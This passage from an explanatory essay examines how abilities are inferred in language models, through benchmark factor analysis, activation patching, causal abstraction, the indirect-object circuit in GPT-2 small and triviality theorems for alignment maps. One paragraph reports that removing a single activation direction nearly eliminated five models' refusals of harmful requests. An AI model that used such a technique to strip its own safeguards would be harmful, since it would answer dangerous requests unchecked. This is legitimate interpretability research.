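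The formula also mispredicted some scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A neuropsychologist would recognise this pattern as a double dissociation and might split the single box into two. Ho and colleagues take it as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things.

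They also tested the index against a result it doesn't include, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models and checked it on the rest. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, against 75 per cent for a similar line based on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. This is a real test, but it is easier than it looks. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so measures that span a long period tend to agree.

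The index therefore withstands the free fitting charge, but the redescription charge is harder to answer. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trait behind the index as a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks". If that is all it is, a model's capability explains its scores no better than opium's "dormitive virtue" explains why it puts people to sleep. Capability estimated from some benchmarks does predict scores on others, but this doesn't do much to answer the charge. Someone who saw opium put people to sleep on Monday could predict that it would do so again on Tuesday without knowing anything about how it works.

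### How many abilities do language models have?

An explanation with several abilities might do better, because it describes how performance is organised. Researchers often use factor analysis, a method from intelligence testing, to look for such an explanation. The method is meant to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that account for how scores on different tests rise and fall together.

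In an early example, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models' results on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. But standard fit statistics showed that the factors predicted the correlations between tasks poorly. One of these statistics, the comparative fit index, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few models, and they found much the same three groups of tasks using a second method better suited to small samples.

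Naming the factors involves another free choice. Before the analysis, one of the researchers had labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to need. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was labelled "domain knowledge", yet it depended more on the "reasoning" factor than any other task did. Two tasks labelled "deductive reasoning" depended on that factor only weakly. Burnell and colleagues suggested that models have to reason "in the moment" to avoid repeating falsehoods, and that the factor may mainly reflect inductive reasoning. Both suggestions are plausible, but they came after the results, and a different pattern would have prompted different ones. It's hard to imagine a pattern that nobody could have named, although the three factors could have failed to fit the scores. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting factors is always somewhat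 subjective.

Later studies found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis, a related method, to the data behind the index. To guard against free fitting, it compared the results with those from random tables of the same shape, which show how much structure the method finds when there is none. The first component accounted for about half the variance, far more than chance would produce, while the second was borderline. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and perhaps maths, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude.

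The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, blame these disagreements mainly on the choice of models and benchmarks. Factor analysis only detects abilities that vary between models. If all ten models in our example can read English, this raises all their scores on a given test by the same amount, so it becomes part of the test's baseline. The same happens if none of them can do long division. A part that every network had would therefore produce no factor, however important it was.

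A factor can also stand for something that isn't an ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor often reflects a model's size (its number of weights). Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted results on new benchmarks better than an existing method. Size helps explain why one model outscores another, but it isn't a part of the network that performs a function.

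### Predicting results on new tests

If the ten models take a twenty-first test, the one-ability explanation has ten more scores to fit but gains only two free numbers, the new test's weight and baseline. Results from two models of different ability are enough to fix both. The explanation then predicts the other eight scores, which were not used to fit it.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made a prediction of this kind. They reduced the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks to three components, which accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance. This is less impressive than it sounds, since eight components would account for all of it. The harder test was to predict how well models would do as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. They fitted the relationship using only models weaker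 than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance. They also published their fitted formulas in advance so that people could check them against future models.

This method still needs some models' results on the new test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoid this by defining the abilities before looking at any scores. They wrote 18 scales, most of which cover abilities such as logical reasoning or areas of knowledge. Each scale describes what a question demands at levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings largely agreed with those of human judges. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success when no other demand is higher. This depends only on the model's own answers, so testing another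 model doesn't change it, though it can change a model's Epoch index.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would get it right. They scored each program by how often it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from tasks in their training data, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of training. On the left-out tasks, a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions scored 0.79.

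But three of the ratings don't concern abilities. They measure how unusual a question is (a model may have memorised a familiar one), how much work it involves, and how hard its answer is to guess. The last of these is outside the 18 scales. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, Zhou and colleagues tried using only these three ratings, and then only the other sixteen.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
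|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 for abilities and knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The 3 others | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The other three ratings alone achieve more than half of the improvement over guessing in every column. The sixteen do nearly as well as the full set, so the two groups must carry much of the same information. For example, hard questions may also tend to be unusual and long.

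Even the top row doesn't show that a model has these abilities, because the programs learned whichever combinations of ratings went with success and never used the ability levels that Zhou and colleagues had worked out. The preprint also describes a simple formula that does use them. It subtracts each demand from the matching ability, turns the differences into probabilities, and averages these in a way that gives serious shortfalls more weight. With the best of three averaging methods, it scored 0.76 on the whole question set. This is well above guessing for a formula with so little freedom to fit the data, and is the most direct support these results give for the abilities themselves.

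Zhou and colleagues also use the abilities to predict how a changed model would perform. They put the quantitative reasoning of one DeepSeek model at 4.5, and argue that reducing it to 3 would hardly affect the model's score on a set of primary-school maths problems, while reducing it to 1 would affect it greatly. The claim is specific, but nobody has reduced that ability in the network, and we can't work out from the scores what we would have to change to do so.

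### Errors, time and working

Scores leave out most of what a model does during a test. To learn how people get their answers, psychologists also look at which mistakes people make, which problems they find harder or solve more slowly, and what they produce before the final answer.

The two ways of multiplying 24 by 89 tend to produce different mistakes. Someone who adds 24 × 9 = 216 and 24 × 80 = 1,920 might forget the final zero of 1,920 and get 216 + 192 = 408. Someone who adds up 89 copies of 24 is more likely to lose count by one and get 2,112 or 2,160. Both methods give the same right answers, so one wrong answer can be better evidence of which method someone used than any number of right ones.

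Mistakes could also help us choose between the two diagrams of the matching task. If the first-pair box in the original sometimes misses a match, the network will get both AABB and AABC wrong, the latter because it will detect no match in either pair. If the rival's "both pairs match" box sometimes misses, the network will get AABB wrong but still get AABC right.

So a network that fails only on inputs like AABB seems to be evidence for the rival. But a defender of the original could say that the third box gives the wrong output when its inputs indicate that both pairs match, which would produce exactly the same errors. Mistakes are useful evidence only if we limit which faults each box can have, just as we had to limit the number of abilities. This evidence is also unavailable when a network gets all 256 inputs right.

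Response time is more useful for language models that write out their reasoning before answering than it was for the matching network, because these models run through their layers again for each word or part of a word they write. If a model wrote far more for 24 × 89 than for 24 × 12, that would suggest it was adding up copies of 24. Relative difficulty is useful even when a model answers at once. Zhou and colleagues found that success generally fell along an S-shaped curve as a question's demands rose, which an average score would not have shown.

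Written working can reveal intermediate states. A person who has written 216 and 1,920 on scrap paper has almost certainly split the problem into parts. A language model's working is weaker evidence, because the model has learned from text in which people show their working, and it might write the usual steps while getting the answer in some other way. We can test this without looking inside the network by changing 216 to 316 in the model's working and letting it continue. A model that relies on that step should answer 2,236. If it still answers 2,136, it either corrected for the error or never needed the step.

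### One ability or many?

None of this shows whether an "ability" is one thing in the network. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways a single dominant component could arise. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, many abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI concludes that, to a first approximation, benchmark scores look the same in both worlds. The "Claudiness" component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

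One could reply that this doesn't matter, because a summary that predicts is still useful. Someone choosing a model for a job needs to know whether it will succeed, not which neurons are responsible. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their predictions to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or to reject questions that a model will probably get wrong. A model's average score can't do this, because it gives every question the same chance of success. The Epoch index lets us compare two models that have never taken the same test. In this sense, we can learn more from boxes inferred from behaviour than from the scores.

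This is a good reply if new tasks resemble old ones. When they don't, someone who only wants predictions also needs to know which world we are in. In the deep world, a model with a high index should do well on a task no developer had thought of, while in the contingent world it might fail completely. Epoch AI proposes checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow the general component, but notes that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

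## What do experiments inside the network add to behavioural data?

Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that do the matching task in different ways. Each has four inputs, A1 to A4, which can be 0 or 1, and an output C, which is 1 for True and 0 for False. The operation "same" gives 1 if the two values it compares are equal and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit M | Circuit M* |
|---|---|
| B1 = same(A1, A2) | D1 = same(A1, A2) |
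| B2 = same(A3, A4) | D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4)) |
| C = same(B1, B2) | C = D2 |

M is the three-box diagram. In M*, D2 computes the whole answer and C copies it. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit depends on D1. The two circuits give the same output for all 16 possible inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

One intervention can distinguish the two circuits. Suppose all four inputs are 0, so both circuits output 1. If we force B1 to 0 in M, C compares that 0 with B2's value of 1, and the output changes to 0. If we force D1 to 0 in M*, the output stays 1. For every input, flipping B1 reverses M's output, but flipping D1 doesn't change M*'s.

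Just recording the values inside the circuits would be less helpful. D1 always equals B1, so an observer looking for something that tracks the first pair would find it in both circuits. D1 and D2 are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so the observer could also work out B2 from them. M* therefore contains all the information in M's boxes, even though its output doesn't depend on D1. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to decoding a word from the ripples that block letters make in a pond. Being able to decode the word wouldn't mean that the pond represents it.

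Recording from inside a network is sometimes enough to distinguish mechanisms that input-output data cannot. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way after a fixed delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay could tell them apart. They calculated that recording a single unit inside would identify the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

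Even the intervention on M and M* settles the matter only if we limit what counts as forcing B1 to 0. Someone could imitate that intervention in M* by forcing D1 to 0 and also rewriting D2's rule, so that D2 is 1 only when the second pair doesn't match. M* would then respond as M does. Geiger and colleagues accept that M* implements M in this loose sense, but say we might not want to explain M*'s success that way.

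### Removing activations and swapping them

In ablation, the simplest intervention, the researcher replaces a part's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input and checks whether the behaviour persists. A study by He and colleagues did this with five language models that refused between 65 and 91 per cent of harmful requests. After the researchers removed a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers in the activations, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of 572 such requests. Adding a direction of this kind made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. An observer who could only predict refusals from the activations, as in Joshi and colleagues' example, would not have known that either change would have this effect.

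The replacement value can be zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on some other input. Zero is often not a neutral choice. If a neuron's activation is normally around 50, later parts may work properly only when they receive roughly 50, so zero will disrupt them even if the neuron carried no information about the input. An average avoids this problem and removes only the information that varies between the inputs used to compute it. If those inputs are all sentences that call for a name, an attention head's average activation can still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name.

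Activation patching uses an activation from another input that the researcher has picked. This lets the researcher predict a particular new answer instead of just a failure. In the matching task, it works like this:

1. Run the network on ABCC. Only the second pair matches, so it should answer False.
2. Run it on DDAB, where the first pair matches, and save the activations of the part that supposedly checks the first pair.
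3. Run it on ABCC again, with the saved activations in place of the part's own.

If the three-box diagram is right, the rest of the network now receives the information that both pairs match, and the answer should change to True. Using BDAC instead of DDAB should leave the answer at False, because its first pair doesn't match either.

### Scoring the match between boxes and network

The theory of causal abstraction turns these predictions into an exact condition. Boxes match a network if

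τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that has a counterpart in the boxes. *L* is the network (the "low-level" system) and *H* is the box diagram (the "high-level" one). Run(*L*, *i*) is the full set of values that the network produces when we run it with the intervention *i* in place, and Run(*H*, ω(*i*)) is the same for the boxes. The function τ is the alignment map, which translates the network's values into values of the boxes, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the boxes. The condition therefore requires two procedures to give the same result. We can intervene on the network and translate what happens, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the boxes.

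In Geiger and colleagues' small network, two neurons with hand-set weights have equal activations exactly when the first input pair matches, so τ gives the first box the value "match" when they are equal. If both input pairs match and we set one of these neurons to 1 while the other stays at 0, ω translates this as forcing the first box to "no match", which makes the diagram output False. The condition fails if the network still outputs True.

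*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this framework to describe ablation, activation patching and most of the field's other methods. Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the diagram. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every box means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the diagram.

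Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline. With 256 inputs, there are 65,536 ways to choose one input to run and one to swap from. In 62.5 per cent of these, the two inputs agree on whether their first pair matches, so according to the diagram the swap should change nothing. A part of the network that has no effect on the output will therefore score 62.5 per cent if the network normally answers correctly.

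A box can also fail this test because the researcher looked for it in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives the example of a two-neuron network that should output True only when both inputs are 1. The first neuron's activation is 0.94 times the first input minus 0.34 times the second. The second neuron's is 0.34 times the first input plus 0.94 times the second. The network outputs True if the activations add up to more than 1.8, and it gives the correct output for all four possible inputs.

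We can now run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but swap in the first neuron's activation from the inputs 1 and 1. If that neuron stood for the first input, the network would act as though both inputs were 1 and answer True. But the total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers False. Each neuron mixes the two inputs, as if someone had plotted them on a graph and turned the paper by 20 degrees. Turning it back gives two quantities, each equal to one input, and swapping these always gives the right answer.

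Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher starts with an arbitrary rotation of a layer's activations and assigns some of the rotated quantities to each box. A program then swaps a box's quantities between two inputs, reverses the rotation, and runs the rest of the network. It compares the network's answer with the diagram's and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error, much as training adjusts weights. It repeats this for many pairs of inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many quantities each box needs.

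On the matching task, this search found an alignment for the boxes that check each pair, and the network's behaviour matched the diagram after 100 per cent of swaps. Geiger and colleagues report that no direct match between boxes and groups of neurons had been found without a rotation.

*Finding Alignments* also reports a perfect score that was less informative. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, and the diagram had a box for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further check showed that the activations matched to that box represented the two words separately, not the relation between them. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping their relation, so the score would be the same either way. The same check failed to split the matching network's box into separate items, which is better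 evidence that the network compares the items in each pair than its 100 per cent score alone.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a diagram by swapping many activations that should be interchangeable if the diagram is right. If the first box records only whether the first pair matches, its activations on AABC should be interchangeable with those on any other input whose first pair matches, such as DDCA. The researcher replaces each activation with one from a random input that should work equally well if the diagram is right. If the network gets worse at the task, some activation carried information that the diagram leaves out.

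A thorough version makes separate swaps for every route through the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) say in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this is often impractical because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. The language model GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A route can go through any one head in each layer or skip the layer, so there are 13¹² routes, or about 23 trillion, counting only attention heads.

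### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is one in GPT-2 small, described by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They investigated how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time. They concluded that, roughly, the model finds all the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains, using 26 attention heads of seven kinds.

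| Kind of head | Its job in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | Detects, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared |
| Induction | Detects the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
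| Name mover | Copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | Pushes the output away from the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name when the name movers are missing |

They found the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head passes along some connections but not others. Working backwards from the output, they identified the heads that affected it directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on.

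They also tested some heads outside the task. On sequences of random words, the duplicate token heads attended strongly to earlier occurrences of the current word. In 1983, Cummins asked for this kind of independent evidence for a smaller capacity, and it's easier to get when we can examine one part at a time.

Wang and colleagues then set three criteria for the circuit as a whole. They measured performance as the model's score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

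- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should perform as well as the model. It fell short by 0.46, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.
- **Completeness:** removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should leave them performing equally well. This was roughly true for heads chosen at random and for whole kinds of head. But a deliberate search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score.
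- **Minimality:** every head should make a difference, at least when certain others are missing. Each one changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the model's score.

The second result is the most worrying because some combinations of heads mattered far more to the circuit than to the model, so the model must have had other ways to get the answer. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A simpler circuit, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's score, but it was easier to show that this circuit was incomplete.

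### Backup parts

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, performance fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads had unexpectedly begun to do the copying. They suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar behaviour in another language model, where a later layer appeared to compensate after researchers ablated a layer of attention heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines individual heads in Pythia-1B and reports that many in later layers showed imperfect repair. These results weaken the inference from ablation to importance, because removing a part that normally does most of a computation can have little effect.

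Removing one thing at a time can mislead for a similar reason. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tests six models on the indirect-object task and measures how reliably each one favours the right name, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In five of them, removing a few directions at the second mention of the repeated name left a score of 0.76 to 0.88, and removing a few at the end of the sentence left 0.72 to 0.97. Removing both sets lowered the score to 0.55 or less. Someone who had tried only one removal might have concluded that those directions hardly mattered. In some of the models, though, removing more directions at one place was enough, so part of the apparent redundancy came from removing too few.

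The label "backup" is also open to the redescription charge, because it only describes what researchers saw after the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a different function for these parts. On their account, some later parts push against the answer all the time, in proportion to the signal from an earlier part. When a researcher removes the signal, the pushing stops, which looks like a repair. They express a part's contribution to the answer as

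contribution = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the earlier signal. It is 1 in normal conditions, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the signal is what it would be for the opposite answer. "Own" is what the part contributes without the signal, and γ says how strongly it responds. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the part contributes −2 normally and +1 once the signal has gone.

The two accounts predict different results when the signal is only partly removed. A spare should do nothing new until the signal has fallen far enough to switch it on, whereas a counterweight's response should follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. They fitted lines to results at three signal strengths, then predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of each part's range. Of 81 parts, 52 were counterweights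 and 16 pushed in the same direction as the signal. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the formula, all as counterweights. The other three might still be spares. A curve might also fit the results, but they count against a sudden switch in most of the parts tested.

This example shows how finer interventions can help decide between two accounts. Both can be made to fit the single result of complete removal, but one predicts the series of results from partial removal much better.

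### One circuit, many scores

Ahmad and colleagues also show why the choice of ablation matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one. Setting it to 4 removes the signal. A researcher might expect setting it to 0 to do the same, but that makes λ equal to −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong as on the false statement.

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation test, including which kind of component to ablate, what to replace its activation with, and whether to do this at every word or only some. Seven earlier circuit studies used seven different combinations. Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit and found that its score depended heavily on these choices.

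Wang and colleagues had described their circuit partly by its connections, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the scores rose substantially. When they restricted this ablation to the word positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the typical score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because this version of the test best represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The scores fell when Miller and colleagues swapped in activations from individual sentences instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every word.

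Even the order of averaging changes a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit gets 2 out of 2.5, or 80 per cent. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 50 and 200, which average 125. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. The scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

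Some of this variation can be explained. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so the connection seems unnecessary when its activation is swapped for one from a different input. It seems essential when the activation is set to zero, because that destroys the position information. Both results are correct, but they concern slightly different tasks, since the task tested by zeroing includes working out the position. Three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they used the same kind of ablation that was used to define it.

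A faithfulness score doesn't mean much unless we know how the researcher did the ablation. A circuit can still fail any one version of the test, so this doesn't make circuits vacuous. But the version is another thing the researcher can choose freely. Three yes-or-no decisions give eight versions, and someone who tries them all and reports only the best score will find it easier to support a bad circuit.

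### What remains of the circle

Interventions don't fully escape the boxology objection, because researchers also use them to choose the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which begins with a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success. It introduces an algorithm called ACDC that automates the next stage:

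1. Draw the network as a graph, with arrows for the connections between its components.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
3. At each connection, swap in an activation from a contrasting prompt and measure how much the output changes.
4. Delete the connection if the change is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise keep it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares this to clearing a tangle of cables until only the necessary ones remain. But the algorithm keeps a connection because of its effect on a particular behaviour with particular prompts, so finding that the surviving circuit reproduces that behaviour on those prompts partly just confirms that the algorithm worked. The algorithm also has many possible circuits to choose from, since GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone can form 2¹⁴⁴ different sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

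Such a large choice doesn't guarantee a good fit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives faithfulness scores for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2 using different versions of the indirect-object task, keeping 5 per cent of the connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on similar sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. But the circuit found on three-person sentences scored −0.85 on those same sentences, so the search failed even on the data it was using. This method therefore couldn't find a faithful circuit of that size, and we can't tell from these scores whether the two versions of the task use different circuits.

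Distributed alignment search has a similar problem, because it learns the rotation from the results of swaps. A rotation of *n* quantities has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 free angles. For sixteen neurons that's 120 angles, far fewer than the 65,536 possible swaps for each box in the matching task. A layer of GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers for each word, so the rotation has 294,528 angles, and a researcher may have only a few thousand prompts. Geiger and colleagues worry that a box found this way might exist only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and that more powerful search tools increase the danger.

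Testing on new prompts helps with accidental patterns in the original set, but new prompts from the same templates will share whatever is peculiar to those templates. The test also still measures the same behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. Wang and colleagues' 87 per cent is a measure of behavioural faithfulness. It shows that the 26 heads can together do most of the task, but not that each does the job its name suggests, for which the tests on random words are better evidence.

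Networks with the same behaviour can have different circuits, so a defender can reply that a circuit does more than redescribe behaviour. A study by He and colleagues used 30 small networks trained to report whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones, all of which reached 100 per cent accuracy. In each network, the researchers looked for the smallest group of units whose activations could be replaced with those from another input to change the answer to match that input at least nine times in ten. The group contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

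They also examined ten training runs of a language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random starting points. All ten were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate on the indirect-object task, but the number of heads needed to carry the answer ranged from one to five. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent for most of training, while the share of prompts on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from 93 to 29 per cent. Accuracy alone could not have revealed these differences. They are only counts of parts, though, and two networks that need different numbers of heads might still follow the same steps of finding the names, discarding the repeated one and copying the other.

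## Can any set of boxes be matched to any network?

An intervention can test a box only if an alignment map connects the box to some of the network's activations. Researchers choose this map, usually by searching for one that works. If any map is allowed, every diagram might pass the test. Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

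### Rocks and walls

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that an object carries out a computation if we can map its physical states onto the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. In 1988 he argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a program alternates between "on" and "off". A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its states over four seconds r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "on" means "r1 or r3" and "off" means "r2 or r4", the rock has run the program. The same method works for any program that takes no input. In 1992 John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern of moving molecules in it must have the same structure as the program.

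Putnam's mapping is an extreme case of free fitting, because we can write it down only after seeing what the rock did. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object implements a computation only if it *would* also have followed the computation's rules from other starting states. A computer that starts at "off" goes to "on", but Putnam's mapping doesn't specify what the rock would have done from a different start. Chalmers also required the computation's state to have several components, each matched to a separate part of the object. Those parts must affect one another in the same way the components do.

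Causal abstraction requires that interventions on the network and on the diagram have matching effects, which is a precise version of Chalmers's demand. Geiger and colleagues point out that a recent theorem about neural networks amounts to an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, although causal abstraction might seem to exclude such tricks.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, make five assumptions:

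1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is big enough to give each box its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
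5. The network does the task correctly.

They prove that, in that case, any diagram that does the task matches the network perfectly under some alignment map. The match holds for every swap of activations between inputs, including swaps for several boxes at once.

The matching task illustrates the proof. We number the 256 inputs in alphabetical order, so that ABCC is 27 and DDAB is 242. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so a map can rewrite the layer's sixteen activations as sixteen copies of the input's number. We assign the first copy to the box that checks the first pair and leave the other fifteen for everything else.

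Running the network on ABCC gives sixteen 27s, and swapping in the first box's number from DDAB gives 242 followed by fifteen 27s. No input produces this combination, so we may decide which activations it stands for. In the diagram, the first pair now matches because it comes from DDAB, and the second matches because it comes from ABCC, so the output is True. We therefore pick activations that make the rest of the network output True, which exist by the third assumption. Some of these are always unused, since a tiny change to suitable activations leaves the output the same. Once we have done this for all 65,280 mixed combinations, every swap of this box gives the diagram's output. Swapping several boxes at once requires a longer table, but the method is the same.

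The network contributes almost nothing to this match, because we looked up the diagram's answer in a table and wrote it into the network. With a different table, the rival diagram, with one box for "both pairs match" and another for "neither pair matches", would pass just as well. The three-box diagram would also pass on a network that had stored 256 separate answers, provided its layers kept the inputs distinct.

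The second assumption is the easiest to violate. In the small network whose weights Geiger and his co-authors set by hand, the two neurons for the first pair are both zero whenever the inputs in that pair match. That layer doesn't distinguish two 0s from two 1s, so no map can recover the first input from it. A network that discards information therefore can't be matched to some diagrams. But trained networks may seldom discard it completely. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a network trained on the matching task and found no two with the same activations. Nine repetitions gave the same result. They also proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct.

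### Fitting the maps in practice

The theorem is about which maps exist, but a researcher still has to find one. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a small reversible neural network that can also bend and stretch the activations. They tried three diagrams on the matching network: one with a box for each pair, one with a box for the first pair only, and one whose only box copies the first item. A part with no effect on the output would score about 50 per cent in these tests, because each pair matched half the time.

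With rotations, the two diagrams that compare pairs scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, but with the flexible map they scored nearly 100 per cent in every layer. Whether the comparisons seemed easiest to find early in the network therefore depended on how powerful the map was. The flexible map even scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, which had not learned to compare anything.

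The diagram that copies the first item stayed at around 50 per cent whichever map Sutter and colleagues used. A perfect map should exist for it too, so the search must have failed to find it. The flexible map scored no more than 55 per cent even on the 1,280,000 swaps it was fitted to. When they fitted it to only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99 per cent on those, probably by memorising them.

The trained network also makes this diagram hard to fit, because it moves inputs with the same pattern of matches close together. Among the raw inputs, the distance between the closest two with the same pattern was about half the distance between the closest two with different patterns. By the third layer, that fraction had fallen to about a forty-fifth. To tell such inputs apart, a map must pick up tiny differences. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that Sutter and colleagues found it hard to learn the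 maps that the theorem says exist. That is true of this diagram, but the other two were easy to fit.

Sutter and colleagues also tested four Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million weights, on the indirect-object task, in which the model has to supply the name that isn't repeated. Only the two largest models ever learned the task. The diagram had one box, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair. The flexible map gave a perfect score on all four models before they had been trained. The untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and the map must have supplied the ability itself.

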